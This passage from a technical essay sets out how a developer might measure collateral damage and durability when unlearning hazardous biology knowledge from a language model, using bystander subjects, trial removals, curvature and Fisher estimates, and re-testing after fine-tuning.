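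A language model generated those questions, and no biologist checked them. The original score of 98% also suggests that they were easier than the ordinary biology questions, perhaps because the wrong options were obvious. A developer should have specialists write or check questions on subjects such as immunology, vaccine design and clinical microbiology.

Some bystanders should be unrelated to biology. Thede and colleagues found that performance in other languages fell by up to 29.4% after instruction fine-tuning, more than most other abilities. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that averages can hide damage to a few examples, so the developer should also look at the worst-affected questions. None of the test questions should come from the retain set. Dolgova and Stich proved for a simple classifier that training on retained examples can repair the model's answers to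 those examples but not to similar new ones.

The developer could rank 20 candidate bystanders by the distance between their centres and the forget set's. In the control experiment in *PreUnlearn*, however, distance and other simple comparisons of the centres had rank correlations of only 0.35 to 0.60 with the damage. Distance alone could miss cases like the damage to entailment after training on random answers to science questions, so it would be sensible to keep the eight closest subjects and add four at random from the other twelve.

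The developer should then run trials to measure the effects directly. They could choose four subjects, such as hazardous biology, immunology, organic chemistry and contract law, and remove each one from fresh copies of the model at three strengths, with two random seeds per strength. After each of these 24 runs, they would test the model on all four subjects and the other shortlisted bystanders. Each subject needs one set of questions for designing the removal and another for measuring its effects, as in the experiments by Das and Roy.

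To find which effect is stronger, one trial can remove hazardous biology and measure the damage to immunology, and another can do the reverse at the same dose. A third trial that removes contract law serves as a control, showing how easily each of the two subjects is damaged by the removal of unrelated knowledge. The trials could use a smaller model from the same family, but the evidence that the direction of the asymmetry carries over between model sizes comes from fine-tuning and may not apply to removal.

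The reverse trials help the developer decide what to do after removing hazardous biology, but they aren't needed to estimate the damage from removing it. If the model gets worse at immunology, the obvious repair is to train it on immunology again, which could bring the hazardous knowledge back. The developer should therefore also train an unlearned copy on immunology and test it on hazardous biology.

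The same trials make it possible to measure curvature without calculating the full Hessian. Let $\delta$ be the weight change from a weak trial removal. The developer measures the immunology loss $L$ at the original weights $\theta$, and again after adding and subtracting $\delta$. Then

$$\text{slope}=\frac{L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta-\delta)}{2},\qquad \text{curvature}=\frac{L(\theta+\delta)+L(\theta-\delta)-2L(\theta)}{2}.$$

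These are the two terms in the formula for the change in loss. If the three losses are 2.00, 2.03 and 2.01, the slope term is 0.01 and the curvature term is 0.02. For an update four times as long in the same direction, the slope term grows by a factor of 4 and the curvature term by a factor of 16, so the predicted rise is $0.04+0.32=0.36$. Repeating the measurement for the hazardous-biology loss, along the update that removes immunology, predicts the interference in the other direction.

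An approximation that needs only one pass through some text takes less compute. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) estimates a diagonal Fisher matrix, which averages the squared gradient for each weight, and uses it to discourage changes to sensitive weights. To forecast damage to immunology, the developer would need to calculate the matrix on immunology text instead of the paper's generic text. This approximation ignores interactions between weights. Both approaches become unreliable when the final update is much larger than the trial or points in another direction.

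Before the full removal, the developer should write down the predicted loss for each bystander and the largest loss they would accept. They should then run the same tests on the final model, do some ordinary fine-tuning, and test it on hazardous biology again. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that RMU reduced a Qwen3.5 model's score on hazardous biology from 83.2% to 44.1%, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it back to 78.3%. Without the test after fine-tuning, a developer could accept collateral damage in exchange for a removal that doesn't last.

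If a bystander capability declines by more than the limit, the developer can add material on that subject to the retain set and repeat the trials. The next test needs new questions because the old ones have influenced the design.
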